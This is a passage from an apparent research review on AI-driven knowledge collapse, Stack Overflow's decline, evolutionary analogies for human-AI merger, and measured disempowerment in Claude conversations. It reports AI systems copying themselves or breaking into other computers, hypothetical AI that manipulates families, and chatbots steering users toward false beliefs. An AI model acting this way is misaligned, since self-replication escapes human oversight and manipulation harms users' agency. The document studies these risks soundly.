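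Better sharing also helps protect the community from collapse. If each unit of effort adds 0.15 instead of 0.1, collapse becomes inevitable only above an accuracy of 0.6. At an accuracy of 0.5, the community's knowledge settles at 0.60 instead of falling to zero.

### Why more accurate advice can leave people worse off

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, an estimate with a precision of 1 has a 68% chance of being close enough. The chance rises to 95% at a precision of 4 and 99.7% at a precision of 9, so each improvement in precision helps less than the one before.

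Suppose a decision succeeds only if both estimates are close enough. With a precision of 4 for general knowledge and 1 for context-specific knowledge, it succeeds 65% of the time. If AI raises context-specific precision to 4, and general precision falls to 3 because people make less effort, the success rate rises to 87%. If a better AI then raises context-specific precision to 9, but general precision falls to 1, the success rate drops to 68%. The declines in general knowledge are invented, but in the full model, under one mild extra assumption, welfare also rises with AI accuracy up to some point and then falls, even after counting the effort people save.

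Pooling knowledge among more people always helps, because the same effort then teaches more people, and their better general knowledge gives them more reason to make an effort. But the gains diminish as the pool grows. In very large communities, the level of AI accuracy that makes collapse inevitable rises only with the logarithm of the size of the pool, so a community would have to square that size to tolerate AI that is twice as accurate.

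### Machines that add to general knowledge

The basic model assumes AI adds nothing to general knowledge. In one extension, more accurate AI also pools people's knowledge better. General knowledge still vanishes as accuracy grows without limit, even if pooling improves exponentially, as long as pooling's growth rate is less than ε/2.

In another extension, AI produces some general knowledge by itself through synthetic data, as programs do when they play Go against themselves or search for proofs a computer can check. Knowledge then never falls to zero, but more accurate advice still reduces it.

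According to Kallel and El Louadi (2026) in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, the model's most vulnerable assumption is that AI creates no general knowledge. They cite AlphaFold, a DeepMind system whose predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist. They also suggest that AI could help people share more of what they learn, for instance by documenting an engineer's one-off repair.

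The synthetic-data extension only partly addresses this criticism, because it assumes that AI contributes a fixed amount. Kallel and El Louadi let the contribution grow as AI improves, and the stock of knowledge can then rise instead of falling. Their version seems more realistic for systems far more capable than people, so the model is a weak basis for predicting that such systems would reduce the world's total knowledge. The model may still be right about how much people know, since a machine can prove a theorem that nobody understands.

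The assumption that personal advice is worthless without general knowledge is also doubtful for very capable AI. A patient who takes the right drug can recover without knowing any pharmacology. If the AI understands the disease and prescribes the drug, people could keep making good decisions after losing their own general knowledge, but they would depend entirely on the AI staying accurate.

The equations keep the AI's accuracy fixed however much general knowledge the community loses. Kallel and El Louadi say the model predicts that AI's advice will eventually get worse, but in the equations the advice becomes useless only because people can no longer apply it. In real systems, the advice itself might also get worse. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) models a society in which developers train AI on the output of earlier AI, which can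 make it less accurate and less varied. The harm depends on how severe this deterioration is and how strong people's incentive to do the work would be without AI.

### How sharply people would cut their effort

Collapse depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary between fields, because doctors and engineers have licences, reputations and legal liability to protect, and many enjoy knowing their subject. Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar point about compulsory medical training. Such rules can sustain effort for decades, but a government might shorten the training once machines did most of the diagnosis.

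The threshold also depends on how closely the two kinds of learning are linked. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a third extension as letting people choose what to learn, although people don't choose β, which is fixed. In this extension, effort *e* contributes to general knowledge in proportion to *e*^β, and collapse is stable if the elasticity is above 4/β. If β is 0.5, even a little effort produces a fair amount of general knowledge, and the threshold rises to 8.

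Kallel and El Louadi propose measuring people's response by comparing teams or firms that adopt AI at different times and counting public contributions such as documentation. They want researchers to distinguish people who contribute less from people who stop altogether, and they warn that the response over a few years may differ from the response over decades. Even a good study of this kind would measure how contributions respond to AI, while the threshold of 4 concerns how effort responds to its reward, so researchers would also have to estimate how much AI had reduced that reward.

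People might start learning again when AI gives them wrong answers. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people can learn for themselves or copy others, including an AI system. Copying takes little effort, but it does not make the population better off overall, because copiers depend on others to keep up with a changing world. This result is known as Rogers' paradox. The population does benefit when people who have copied a wrong answer go back and learn for themselves. But they can only do this if they can tell that the answer was wrong and still know how to learn the subject.

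### Older experts

Everyone in Acemoglu and colleagues' model lives for one period and has the same motives. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that real communities include older experts who teach because they care about their successors or their field. AI does not remove these experts' reason to teach, because they don't teach to solve problems of their own. Robbins compares them to the older women described in anthropology. In every human population studied, about a third of adult women are past childbearing age and still productive, and their help lets children spend longer learning.

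Robbins points out that such experts would have the same effect as synthetic data, since they keep contributing when everyone else's effort falls. In the made-up illustration, suppose they add 0.01 each period, a tenth of what the community could add if everyone made full effort. Knowledge then settles at 0.44 instead of zero when AI accuracy is 0.5, and at 0.10 when AI is perfect.

However, if AI does the work that used to train beginners, few people will be able to replace these experts when they retire, so the experts may only delay a collapse by a generation. Robbins proposes permanent posts in which senior practitioners check AI's output and correct the knowledge it relies on. These posts would pay people to maintain general knowledge directly.

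### What happened to Stack Overflow

The evidence most often cited for the model comes from Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) reports that new questions fell from 108,563 in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 25,566 in December 2024. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives 17,938 for December 2024, perhaps partly because its data leave out deleted questions. It also reports 3,314 questions in December 2025 and 1,442 in July 2026, which is 99.3% below the peak of March 2014.

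AI can't explain the whole decline. *Questions Humans Still Ask* (Poleg, 2026) emphasises that the peak came more than eight years before ChatGPT, and Techzine reports that many users also blame hostile moderators. To isolate the effect of AI, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared Stack Overflow with other platforms and found that its activity fell by about 25% relative to them in the six months after ChatGPT's release. But *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) objects that this comparison would also capture anything else that affected only Stack Overflow.

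The questions that remain are harder. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used AI to classify 54,600 questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from an average of 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. Basic questions declined mainly in subjects the site already covered extensively, where AI is likely to be most useful. Han and colleagues conclude that AI erodes easy knowledge first while more complex knowledge persists.

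That conclusion is too reassuring, because these are shares of a shrinking total. If those shares held across the whole site, programmers asked about 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022 but only about 1,800 in December 2025. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) also cites research in which the decline was concentrated among newer users while experienced ones stayed active. A community can rely on its existing experts for years, but it may be failing to train new ones.

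### Whether the discussion vanished or moved

People have not generally stopped asking one another for help. Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 Reddit communities that offer practical advice, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by 5% relative to the same months a year earlier and to the hobby communities. The results rule out a fall of more than 3.4%.

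Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT was released. They found that posting trends in different types of community were already diverging by as much as other studies attribute to AI. For example, communities for idle curiosity lost 18% of their posts after the release, but they had been shrinking at that rate for years.

Six months is early in the adoption of AI. By 2024 and 2025, posts in the advice communities were 24% higher relative to the hobby communities, but changes to Google's search results may have sent more people to Reddit. AI-written posts do not seem to have offset a large fall in human-written ones, since their share rose by only an estimated two or three percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones.

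This evidence doesn't show where Stack Overflow's programmers went, but Kallel and El Louadi suggest that much of their reasoning may have moved to private chats and companies' internal documents. Other programmers can't learn from a solution in a private chat unless the AI company trains its next model on the conversation. In that case other people may benefit, but the company controls the record and nobody else can correct it.

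The number of questions is also a poor measure of new knowledge. If an AI system can answer a question correctly from existing documents, another public answer would add little. The loss that matters in the model is of solutions to problems nobody has yet solved in public, such as a fault in newly released software. Researchers could count how often programmers still publish such solutions, and test whether AI systems get worse at subjects where programmers have stopped.

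### Limiting the accuracy of AI

Acemoglu and colleagues consider a regulator who adds random errors to AI's advice. If general knowledge is too low, the regulator first suppresses all advice, so that people have to learn for themselves. Once knowledge has recovered, the regulator allows advice up to the accuracy that maximises long-run welfare. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) calls this level the "sweet spot".

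The calculation averages welfare over an infinite future, so it leaves out harm done during the transition. A moratorium of any finite length does not change the result, even if patients die because their doctors cannot use AI. The best level of accuracy is also close to the level at which collapse becomes inevitable, at more than 80% of it when collapse is a stable outcome and the community is very large. A regulator who slightly overestimated how much accuracy was safe could therefore cause the collapse that the cap was meant to prevent.

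Kallel and El Louadi consider a general cap politically infeasible, because no developer wants to make its product worse and no country wants to impose a cap alone. They think rules for particular professions are more realistic, since some already restrict how their members give advice. They prefer the model's other remedy, pooling human knowledge better. No amount of pooling is harmful in the model, so nobody would have to calculate a safe limit.

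### Using AI to pool knowledge

An AI system that learns from millions of people might seem the ideal way to pool what they know. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, show how it could distort their knowledge instead. In their model, each person starts with one imperfect piece of evidence about the same fact. All the evidence is equally good, so the best answer is the simple average. People then repeatedly adjust their beliefs towards those of the people they listen to, until everyone agrees. An AI system tells them its own answer as they do so, and updates it by the rule

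new answer = ρ × old answer + (1 − ρ) × average of people's current beliefs

The average can give some people more weight than others, and a low ρ means that the system updates quickly.

Suppose a majority group is twice as large as a minority. It should have two thirds of the influence on the final belief, but if the groups hardly talk to each other, it ends up with nearly four fifths, because members of a larger group have more contacts. An AI system that gives the majority more than four fifths of the weight always makes the final belief less accurate than it would be without AI. Giving the minority extra weight can correct the majority's excess influence, but if people rely on the AI only a little, this works only when the groups are moderately separate. If they mix freely, there is little to correct, and if they are almost completely separate, the minority ends up with too much influence.

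Developers can't know exactly how separate real groups are or how much each relies on AI, so their choice of weights has to work across a wide range of possible societies. In the model, some choices improve people's beliefs across that whole range if the AI updates slowly enough. If it updates too quickly, practically none do, because people's beliefs already reflect the AI's earlier answers and it keeps relearning its own mistakes from them.

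Beliefs improve on every subject if specialised systems each learn about one subject from the people with first-hand knowledge of it, and those people rely on the system more than others do. Replacing these systems with one general system makes beliefs worse on at least one subject. But this comparison favours the specialised systems, because only the general system also learns from people who don't know the subject. Nobody in this model finds new evidence after the start, so it can show how AI might distort what people already know, but not whether they would go on learning.

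## What biological evolution does and does not show

A society can lose knowledge in a few generations while its members' genes hardly change. Over longer periods, AI could change human minds through natural selection if it affects who has children. The history of life also provides precedents for living beside something more capable. Four comparisons are common: organs that shrink when animals stop using them, animals that humans have domesticated, species that compete for the same niche, and separate organisms that merged into one.

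### Disuse and smaller brains

Fish populations that live in dark caves for thousands of generations often lose their eyes. Eyes use energy, so fish with smaller ones may leave more offspring. Selection for sight also weakens in the dark, so mutations that damage the eyes can spread. Disuse alone does not cause the loss, because a fish that never uses its eyes still passes on the genes for them.

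The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks applies similar reasoning to human brains in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Influence Human Evolution?* (2024). In a summary in Worldcrunch, he says that writing and shared knowledge reduced how much each person had to remember, and that human brains shrank as a result. He thinks brains might shrink further if AI takes over more of people's memory. He emphasises that this is speculation, and that smaller heads would make births safer.

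Researchers disagree about whether human brains shrank in the past, though Brooks treats the shrinkage as a fact. DeSilva and colleagues (2021) analysed almost 1,000 skulls and estimated that brains became smaller about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people could manage with smaller brains once they shared knowledge and made decisions in groups, as ants do. Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) reanalysed the data and found no such decline. More than half of the skulls were from the past century, and only 23 were from the period that mattered most. DeSilva's team replied in 2023 that brains had shrunk, but the date and cause were still open questions. Writing is an unlikely cause, since very few people could read 3,000 years ago.

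Brain size is also a poor guide to ability. Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) combined studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Even if larger brains fully caused the higher scores, a fall of one standard deviation in brain size would lower average IQ by less than four points.

Brooks's argument assumes that the demands of thinking and remembering kept human brains large. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, describe a model that casts some doubt on this. The model reproduces many features of how brains grew over the past four million years, but in it large brains evolve as a by-product of selection on traits that determine fertility. People in the model still use their skills to obtain energy from their surroundings, however. If machines fed everyone regardless of skill, the conditions that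 produced large brains would no longer hold.

Smaller brains would spread only if people who have them had more surviving children. Sherwin (2024), in *Pan-Evo*, mentions two reasons they might: large brains use a lot of energy, and large heads make birth dangerous. Both matter less now than for most of human history, because many people have plenty of food and surgeons can deliver babies whose heads are too big for the birth canal. Mitteroecker and colleagues (2016) calculated that caesareans have probably made such babies more common, which is the opposite of the change Brooks expects.

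The remaining route is the slow accumulation of harmful mutations. The geneticist Michael Lynch argued in 2016 that medicine and comfortable living allow mildly harmful mutations to persist, and that the brain is especially vulnerable because so many genes affect it. He thought the damage might be measurable within a few generations, but said nobody had the long-term measurements needed to find out. Most of this weakening of selection happened before AI, so AI could add to the problem only by weakening selection further.

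### How fast genes could change

Animal breeders estimate how quickly a trait will change with a simple equation:

*R* = *h*²*S*

*S* is a trait's average among parents, counting each parent once for every child, minus its average across their whole generation. Heritability, *h*², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. *R* is the resulting change in the trait's average in the next generation.

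Suppose a mental ability has a heritability of 0.5 and parents average 0.02 standard deviations below the mean of their generation. The next generation's mean will be 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.01 standard deviations, lower. At that rate, a fall of one standard deviation, or 15 points on an IQ scale, would take 100 generations, or about 3,000 years. This assumes that the same selection pressure continues throughout, and few features of human society have lasted that long.

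If an ability stops affecting how many children people have, *S* is zero and the equation predicts no change. New mutations could still lower the average ability, but the equation does not include them.

Sherwin expects selection for smaller brains to take much longer, possibly thousands of generations, because the gene variants involved are usually rare and recessive. A recessive variant affects only people who inherit two copies. If 1% of the copies of a gene in a population are the recessive variant, only about one person in 10,000 has two of them. Even if those people had 1% more children than everyone else, the variant would take about 5,000 generations to go from 1% to 2%. But thousands of common variants also affect brain size and mental ability, and selection can act on those immediately, so the breeder's equation is probably a better guide.

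Kong and colleagues (2017) measured selection of this kind in Iceland. They scored each person by adding up gene variants associated with staying longer in education. People with higher scores had fewer children and had them later. Among 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade, three times the rate in the example. The score captures only some of the relevant genes, so the full genetic component might have fallen two or three times as fast. At the upper end, Kong and colleagues' figures imply a loss of roughly 0.3 IQ points per decade.

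Icelanders nevertheless spent far longer in education by the end of this period. IQ scores around the world also rose, by about 2.8 points per decade between 1909 and 2013, according to Pietschnig and Voracek (2015). That is about nine times the rate of the fastest genetic decline. In Norway, where scores rose and then fell, Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) found the same pattern among brothers. A change in which families have children cannot explain a difference between brothers, so the cause must lie in how people live.

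The genetic trend in Iceland began long before AI and might stop or reverse as patterns of childbearing change. It would matter if it continued for 1,000 years, but over one or two centuries, schooling and habits can change people's abilities much more than natural selection can. People can also reverse a bad change in schooling within a generation.

### Tame animals

Most domestic animals have smaller brains than their wild relatives. A dog's brain is about a quarter smaller than that of a wolf of the same size. Balcarcel and colleagues (2021) found a similar difference between domestic cattle and the extinct aurochs, but bulls bred for fighting had larger brains than dairy cattle. This suggests that much of the shrinkage comes from breeding animals to tolerate people.

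The inference that people under the care of capable machines will also become tamer and less intelligent has two weaknesses, apart from the question of who does the breeding. First, domestic animals can be better at some things despite their smaller brains. Dogs, for example, follow human gestures better than wolves do. Brusini and colleagues (2018) scanned rabbits' brains and found that domestic rabbits had a smaller amygdala than wild ones, which is important for fear, but a larger medial prefrontal cortex, which helps to control it. Second, the change can reverse. Pohle and colleagues (2023) reported that mink descended from fur-farm escapees had regained almost all of their wild ancestors' brain size within about 50 generations.

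Domestication is fast because breeders choose which animals reproduce. If a breeder allows only the tamest tenth of each generation to reproduce, those parents are about 1.75 standard deviations tamer than average. With a heritability of 0.5, the next generation will be almost 0.9 standard deviations tamer, a change nearly 90 times as large as the one in the example of human ability. An article from Human Progress uses control over reproduction to distinguish domestic animals from wild ones. By that standard, an AI system has not domesticated a person who depends on it for all her advice.

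Selection can happen without a plan, however. Brooks describes how wolves began to live near people about 30,000 years ago. People killed or chased away the most aggressive, and the calmer ones left more descendants, long before anyone thought of breeding dogs. AI could also cause unplanned selection among people. Brooks suggests that people who can resist compulsive social media might have more children, so resistance would spread.

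If companion chatbots led everyone to have fewer children, for example, the population would shrink but there would be no selection. Suppose instead that the half of the population more susceptible to them has 1.5 children on average and the other half has 1.7. Weighted by number of children, parents would be about 0.05 standard deviations less susceptible than their generation as a whole. If susceptibility has a heritability of 0.5, its average would fall by 0.025 standard deviations per generation, so a fall of one standard deviation would take forty generations, or 1,200 years. Companies would have redesigned the chatbots many times by then.

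To show that AI was causing natural selection in humans, researchers would need evidence that it changed how many children people had and that this effect varied with their genes. They would then expect the favoured genetic variants to become more common in the next generation, especially where people used AI most. heise online's *Research* notes that AI systems already influence how people choose partners, but this is not enough if people with different genes still have the same number of children on average.

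Embryo selection could make the comparison with domestication much closer. Today, parents who use it decide which traits to select for. If they left that decision to an AI system, and most children were born from embryos selected this way, the system would have a breeder's control over reproduction. A government could cause the same problem without AI by setting the criteria itself.

### Competing for a niche

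In the 1930s, the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in the same tubes with the same food. One always drove the other to extinction. When he paired the losing species with a third, both survived because they fed in different parts of the tube. Under the rule ecologists call competitive exclusion, two species that depend on the same scarce resource cannot coexist indefinitely under stable conditions. The winner is the species that can sustain its population when less of the resource is left.

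If people and AI systems depend on the same scarce resource, the rule suggests that the more efficient users will displace the others. Land may be one such resource. Crops usually turn 1% or less of the sunlight they receive into plant matter, while solar panels turn about 20% into electricity. A company that needs power for its machines might therefore outbid a farmer for a field.

Sherwin thinks competition between people and machines could be mild because they do best in different places. People need water and oxygen, which damage machines, while machines can tolerate far more cold and radiation. He suggests intelligent machines might prefer the Moon or Mars, leaving most of the Earth to people.

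That may be true of machines that can build and repair themselves in space. Present-day AI depends on factories and power stations on Earth, and many data centres use fresh water for cooling. Two species can also need the same resource even if each would do best in a different place. The separation Sherwin describes would protect people only if leaving were easier for the machines than taking what they needed on Earth.

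Even where people and AI use the same resource, competitive exclusion does not always follow. In 1961, the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson asked why dozens of species of plankton live together on the same few nutrients. Part of his answer was that conditions change before any species can eliminate the others. In human societies, property rights, taxes and planning laws also affect how people compete for resources. AI systems do not buy land for themselves, so the competition today is between people who own machines and people who do not. The biological rule would become more relevant if machines began to acquire resources for themselves and no government could stop them.

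A related claim is that a species already in a niche prevents others from evolving similar abilities. Mammals lived alongside dinosaurs for more than 100 million years and mostly stayed small. After an asteroid wiped out all dinosaurs except birds, some mammals became enormous. By analogy, humans may now prevent other apes from evolving technology, and AI might prevent humans from becoming more intelligent.

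This analogy fails for abilities that people learn. An animal that eats a plant leaves less for others, but a mathematician can understand a proof without making it any less available to everyone else. Professional Go players made better moves after superhuman programs appeared, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts. Humans also already have these abilities, whereas the small mammals had not yet evolved large bodies.

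Jobs are more like ecological niches. If a law firm needs ten people to review contracts and AI does the work of nine, nine of those jobs disappear, along with the practice they provided. AI can therefore take jobs in which people used to develop an ability, though people can still develop it elsewhere if they have the time and a reason to.

The nearest precedent for two highly intelligent species living side by side is the meeting of modern humans and Neanderthals. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, and competition with modern humans is one of several possible causes. But the two groups interbred, and most people outside Africa still have about 2% Neanderthal DNA. People and machines cannot interbreed, but some biologists think they could combine in another way.

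### How separate organisms became one

About two billion years ago, a bacterium came to live inside another single-celled organism, an archaeon. All plants, animals and fungi descend from that partnership. The bacterium's descendants are mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in human cells. Human mitochondria have only 37 genes left, and genes in the cell's nucleus code for nearly all mitochondrial proteins. Mitochondria cannot live on their own, and they reach the next generation inside the mother's egg.

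The complex cell arose when an archaeon and a bacterium combined, which biologists call a major evolutionary transition in individuality. Natural selection once acted on the two separately. The complex cell now varies, reproduces and passes on its traits as a whole, so selection acts on it as a single evolutionary individual. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, distinguishes two kinds of transition. In a fraternal transition, relatives combine, as cells did in the first animals. In an egalitarian transition, unrelated partners combine, as in the complex cell.

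Not every momentous change is a transition in this sense. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* reports the objection that human language does not qualify, because it did not turn free-living individuals into parts of a larger one. Rainey doubts that human societies could become individuals as beehives have. One society can replace another, but societies do not produce offspring that resemble them.

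The start of any such transition is hard to explain because selection cannot improve how a pair reproduces until the pair already reproduces as a unit. Rainey proposes that outside conditions can at first force the pair to reproduce as a unit, which he calls ecological scaffolding.

He illustrates it with an experiment on two strains of bacteria that differed only in colour, one red and one green. Researchers put a mixed community of the two in each of 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half of the communities and used two samples of about 100 cells from each survivor to start the next 60. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green cells had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they chose the communities with the most even mix of colours, both strains persisted. The researchers had made the communities reproduce, and selection between communities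 outweighed the advantage of green cells within them.

Rainey thinks a law could do the same for people and AI. It would require everyone to have a personal AI system and every child to receive a copy of what the parents' systems had learned. Families would differ in their AI systems, and children would inherit those differences along with their parents' genes. If some combinations of person and AI led to more surviving children, selection would act on the two together. Over time, people and AI might come to need each other so much that the law became unnecessary.

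### Three routes to a merger

Rainey and Hochberg argue in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) that growing dependence could eventually join people and AI into one unit of selection. They suggest that people could become parts of an entity that AI coordinates, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual* (2025).

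AI would be an unusual partner because people made it, whereas the archaeon and the bacterium had separate origins. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) asks whether a lineage can produce its own future partner, and calls a transition that begins this way "autogenic". Transmissible cancers show that a lineage can at least produce a separate one. A tumour that spreads between dogs began as the cells of a single dog and has evolved independently ever since. It has remained a parasite, but Rainey argues that another lineage that arose from its hosts might become part of how they reproduce.

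He describes three routes by which this might happen with AI:

- Persistent AI: large systems that people update but that do not reproduce, much like today's language models. They change the conditions under which people live and have children.
- Replicating AI: systems that copy themselves with variations, evolve as separate lineages and form partnerships with people.
- Inherited AI: systems that parents pass to their children under a stable rule, as in Rainey's imagined law.

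Only replicating AI and inherited AI could produce a new evolutionary individual, because only they would let combinations of people and AI have offspring that resemble those combinations. Persistent AI could greatly alter human evolution without producing such an individual. It would come close if people could have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system, but even then only the people would reproduce.

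Rainey considers inherited AI the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition, but he also suggests that existing businesses may already provide favourable conditions for a similar development. A company that stored its routines, training and decisions in an AI system could produce offspring, which companies do not normally do, by copying that system to new sites and recruiting people to work with it. The new companies would resemble the old one, and competition would favour those that copied themselves most reliably. They would tend to hire and keep people who followed the AI's instructions. Companies could go through many such generations in one human lifetime, so the process would not be slowed by human reproduction. The people would be replaceable staff, however, and their children would have no part in it.

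### What the parts give up

In every known transition, the parts have lost autonomy. Genes in a chromosome no longer replicate independently, and most cells in an animal's body leave no descendants once the animal dies. In the complex cell, the archaeon's side became the nucleus, which controls most of the cell's activity, while the bacterium's descendants, the mitochondria, lost most of their genes. Rainey warns that people could end up in the position of mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Having created AI would not protect them, because selection acting on the combined entity does not depend on which part came first.

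This danger differs from gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence because they are no longer needed. Being needed gives people power only if they can refuse to cooperate and survive doing so. A cell needs its mitochondria, but they have no leverage because they cannot live outside it.

Someone could also reasonably hope for merger. According to a press release carried by idw, the parts lost autonomy in past transitions, but the transitions led to "more complex and stable forms of organisation". A shared fate also tends to align interests. If a family's AI system could survive only through that family's descendants, a system that ruined the family would disappear with it. People who worry that they will be unable to control superior machines might prefer machines that depend on them to survive.

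But selection would align the two partners' reproduction without necessarily aligning their wishes. Suppose one family's system helps its members live as they choose, and they have one child. Another family's system cuts its members off from friends and work until they want only a large family, and they have six children. The second system will spread faster, even if everyone who lives with it would have chosen another life. Stability also benefits the whole, but it can result from the parts being unable to leave.

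### Objections to merger

One objection is that AI is only another tool. Hammers have also affected human survival, and people have improved hammer designs and passed them on for thousands of years. Rainey accepts much of the comparison but replies that AI learns from its user and responds immediately, so each can adapt to the other far faster than people and hammers did. This explains why the partnership might become close, but selection can act on it only if it is heritable.

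Heredity is the weakest point in the case for inherited AI. Rainey says that people and their gut microbes would evolve as a unit only if babies received all their microbes from their mothers and none from anyone else afterwards. By the same standard, a family's AI system would have to change mainly through that family's use of it. But companies regularly replace the models behind their products for all customers at once. A girl who inherited her mother's system in 2050 might find a year later that only the stored memories were still her mother's. If a child's system resembles her parents' no more than it resembles a stranger's, the heritability of that part of the partnership is zero, and by the breeder's equation it will not respond to selection, however large *S* is.

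Human generations are also long. The bacterial communities went through 35 rounds of selection in ten weeks, but 35 human generations would take about 1,050 years. The law would have to stay in force for much of that time despite opposition from people who wanted to wipe their parents' data or choose a better system. Rainey worries that governments or religious groups would use such a law to steer behaviour, which would make the result closer to deliberate breeding than to natural selection.

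The argument about replicating AI depends on whether AI systems could soon evolve for themselves, which is a separate dispute. Boudry, a philosopher, argues in *What Does AI Want?* that today's systems are domesticated. People decide which models to copy, and a deployed model doesn't get copied more by deceiving its users. Viruses and wild animals, by contrast, descend from whatever reproduced most successfully. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be gravely dangerous.

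Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that AI systems are quickly gaining the necessary abilities. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They concede that evolution did not produce this behaviour but argue that such behaviour could allow evolution to begin.

Self-copying alone is not enough for natural selection, because the copies must also differ in ways that they pass on and that affect how well they spread. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, therefore want regulators to test whether a system has all these features, as well as whether it is capable or deceptive. Even if AI lineages evolved freely, they would not necessarily merge with people, and could instead become parasites, like the dog tumour, or ignore people. Open Forum's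 *The evolution of AI* (2026) concludes that current trends in AI are not yet evidence of a major transition, though a symbiosis of people and machines that evolved together would be one.

### What would show a merger under way

According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), Rainey aims to clarify how people could recognise such a transition. This is useful because, for a long time, a merger could look like the ordinary spread of a convenient tool. His institute does not present his three routes as a forecast.

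Better evidence that people and AI were merging into an evolutionary individual than heavy use of AI would be that children's AI systems resembled their parents' more than those of other families, even after updates. Researchers would also need to find that particular combinations of people and AI left more descendants, and that the families' wealth or genes did not fully explain this. The clearest sign would be that these combinations continued to reproduce together after the law or company that once required it was gone. Heavy use would not be evidence of merger, since people depend on electricity without forming an evolutionary individual with it. Rainey notes that parents already pass on phones along with their apps and subscriptions, but this is a very weak form of inheritance, and nobody has shown that it affects how many grandchildren those parents have.

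A merged human-AI unit might reproduce as a single individual without thinking as one. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, distinguishes the two and describes five levels at which a person's thinking can depend on AI. At the lowest level, the person uses AI for single tasks and could stop without changing how they think. At the intermediate levels, the person and the system develop stable routines and a shared record of past exchanges. At the highest level, the two jointly maintain memories that guide the person's language, plans and feelings, and that the person can still correct. Shi considers the first two levels common today and the highest "not established".

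Under his test for the highest level, if a woman comes to remember a family quarrel differently, the AI system's record should change, and retrieving that record should measurably alter how she later remembers or reasons about the quarrel. The same memory should also affect tasks unrelated to the original conversation. Defenders of the extended mind might accept weaker evidence that the system was part of her mind. Researchers could look for such changes by following people for a few years, whereas evidence of an evolutionary merger would take many generations to collect. A person's thinking could therefore become inseparable from an AI system long before natural selection had any effect on the two together.

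## How much people decide today when AI is involved

Researchers have begun to measure how much people already leave to AI in private conversations, laboratory puzzles and software companies. Most of these studies examine whether people form their own aims and beliefs, which is one part of agency. Fewer examine whether people have real options, affect what happens or are needed.

### A week of conversations with Claude

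Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. They count a conversation as disempowering if it moves someone towards false beliefs, value judgments that are not really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured a conversation's potential to disempower. Claude itself rated each conversation from "none" to "severe". Asking Claude whether to send a message immediately is a mild case of handing over actions, and letting it make many decisions in several areas of life is a severe one.

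Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI could seriously distort someone's beliefs, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but fewer than 1% of those about software development. The overall rate is low partly because around 40% of all the conversations with Claude were about software.

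In the worrying conversations, Claude often told users that a partner was "toxic" or wrote romantic messages for them to send word for word. Some users came back to say they regretted it. The researchers found signs that people had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They found no such signs for value judgments. They could detect harm only if it showed in the same conversation, so they could miss people who see nothing wrong with the influence, such as the young engineer who takes her politics from a persuasive assistant.

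In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of positive ratings than average. So did conversations in which people had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were lower where people had acted against their values, probably because many of them already regretted it. This supports the worry that an AI trained to win approval could weaken people's agency and still win it. However, when Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, it did not clearly favour or discourage disempowering answers.

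The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. People may have been handing more over to AI, or different people may have been leaving ratings. For example, as models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer users have reason to complain about bad code, so personal conversations make up more of the rated conversations.

The exact rates are uncertain. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because it counts one rating of "moderate" and another of "severe" as agreement. The study also looked at conversations one at a time, so it cannot show whether a person's judgment changes over years of asking for advice.

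### Accepting wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people questions adapted from a test in which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. For example, if a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball, many people first think the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and others wrongly.

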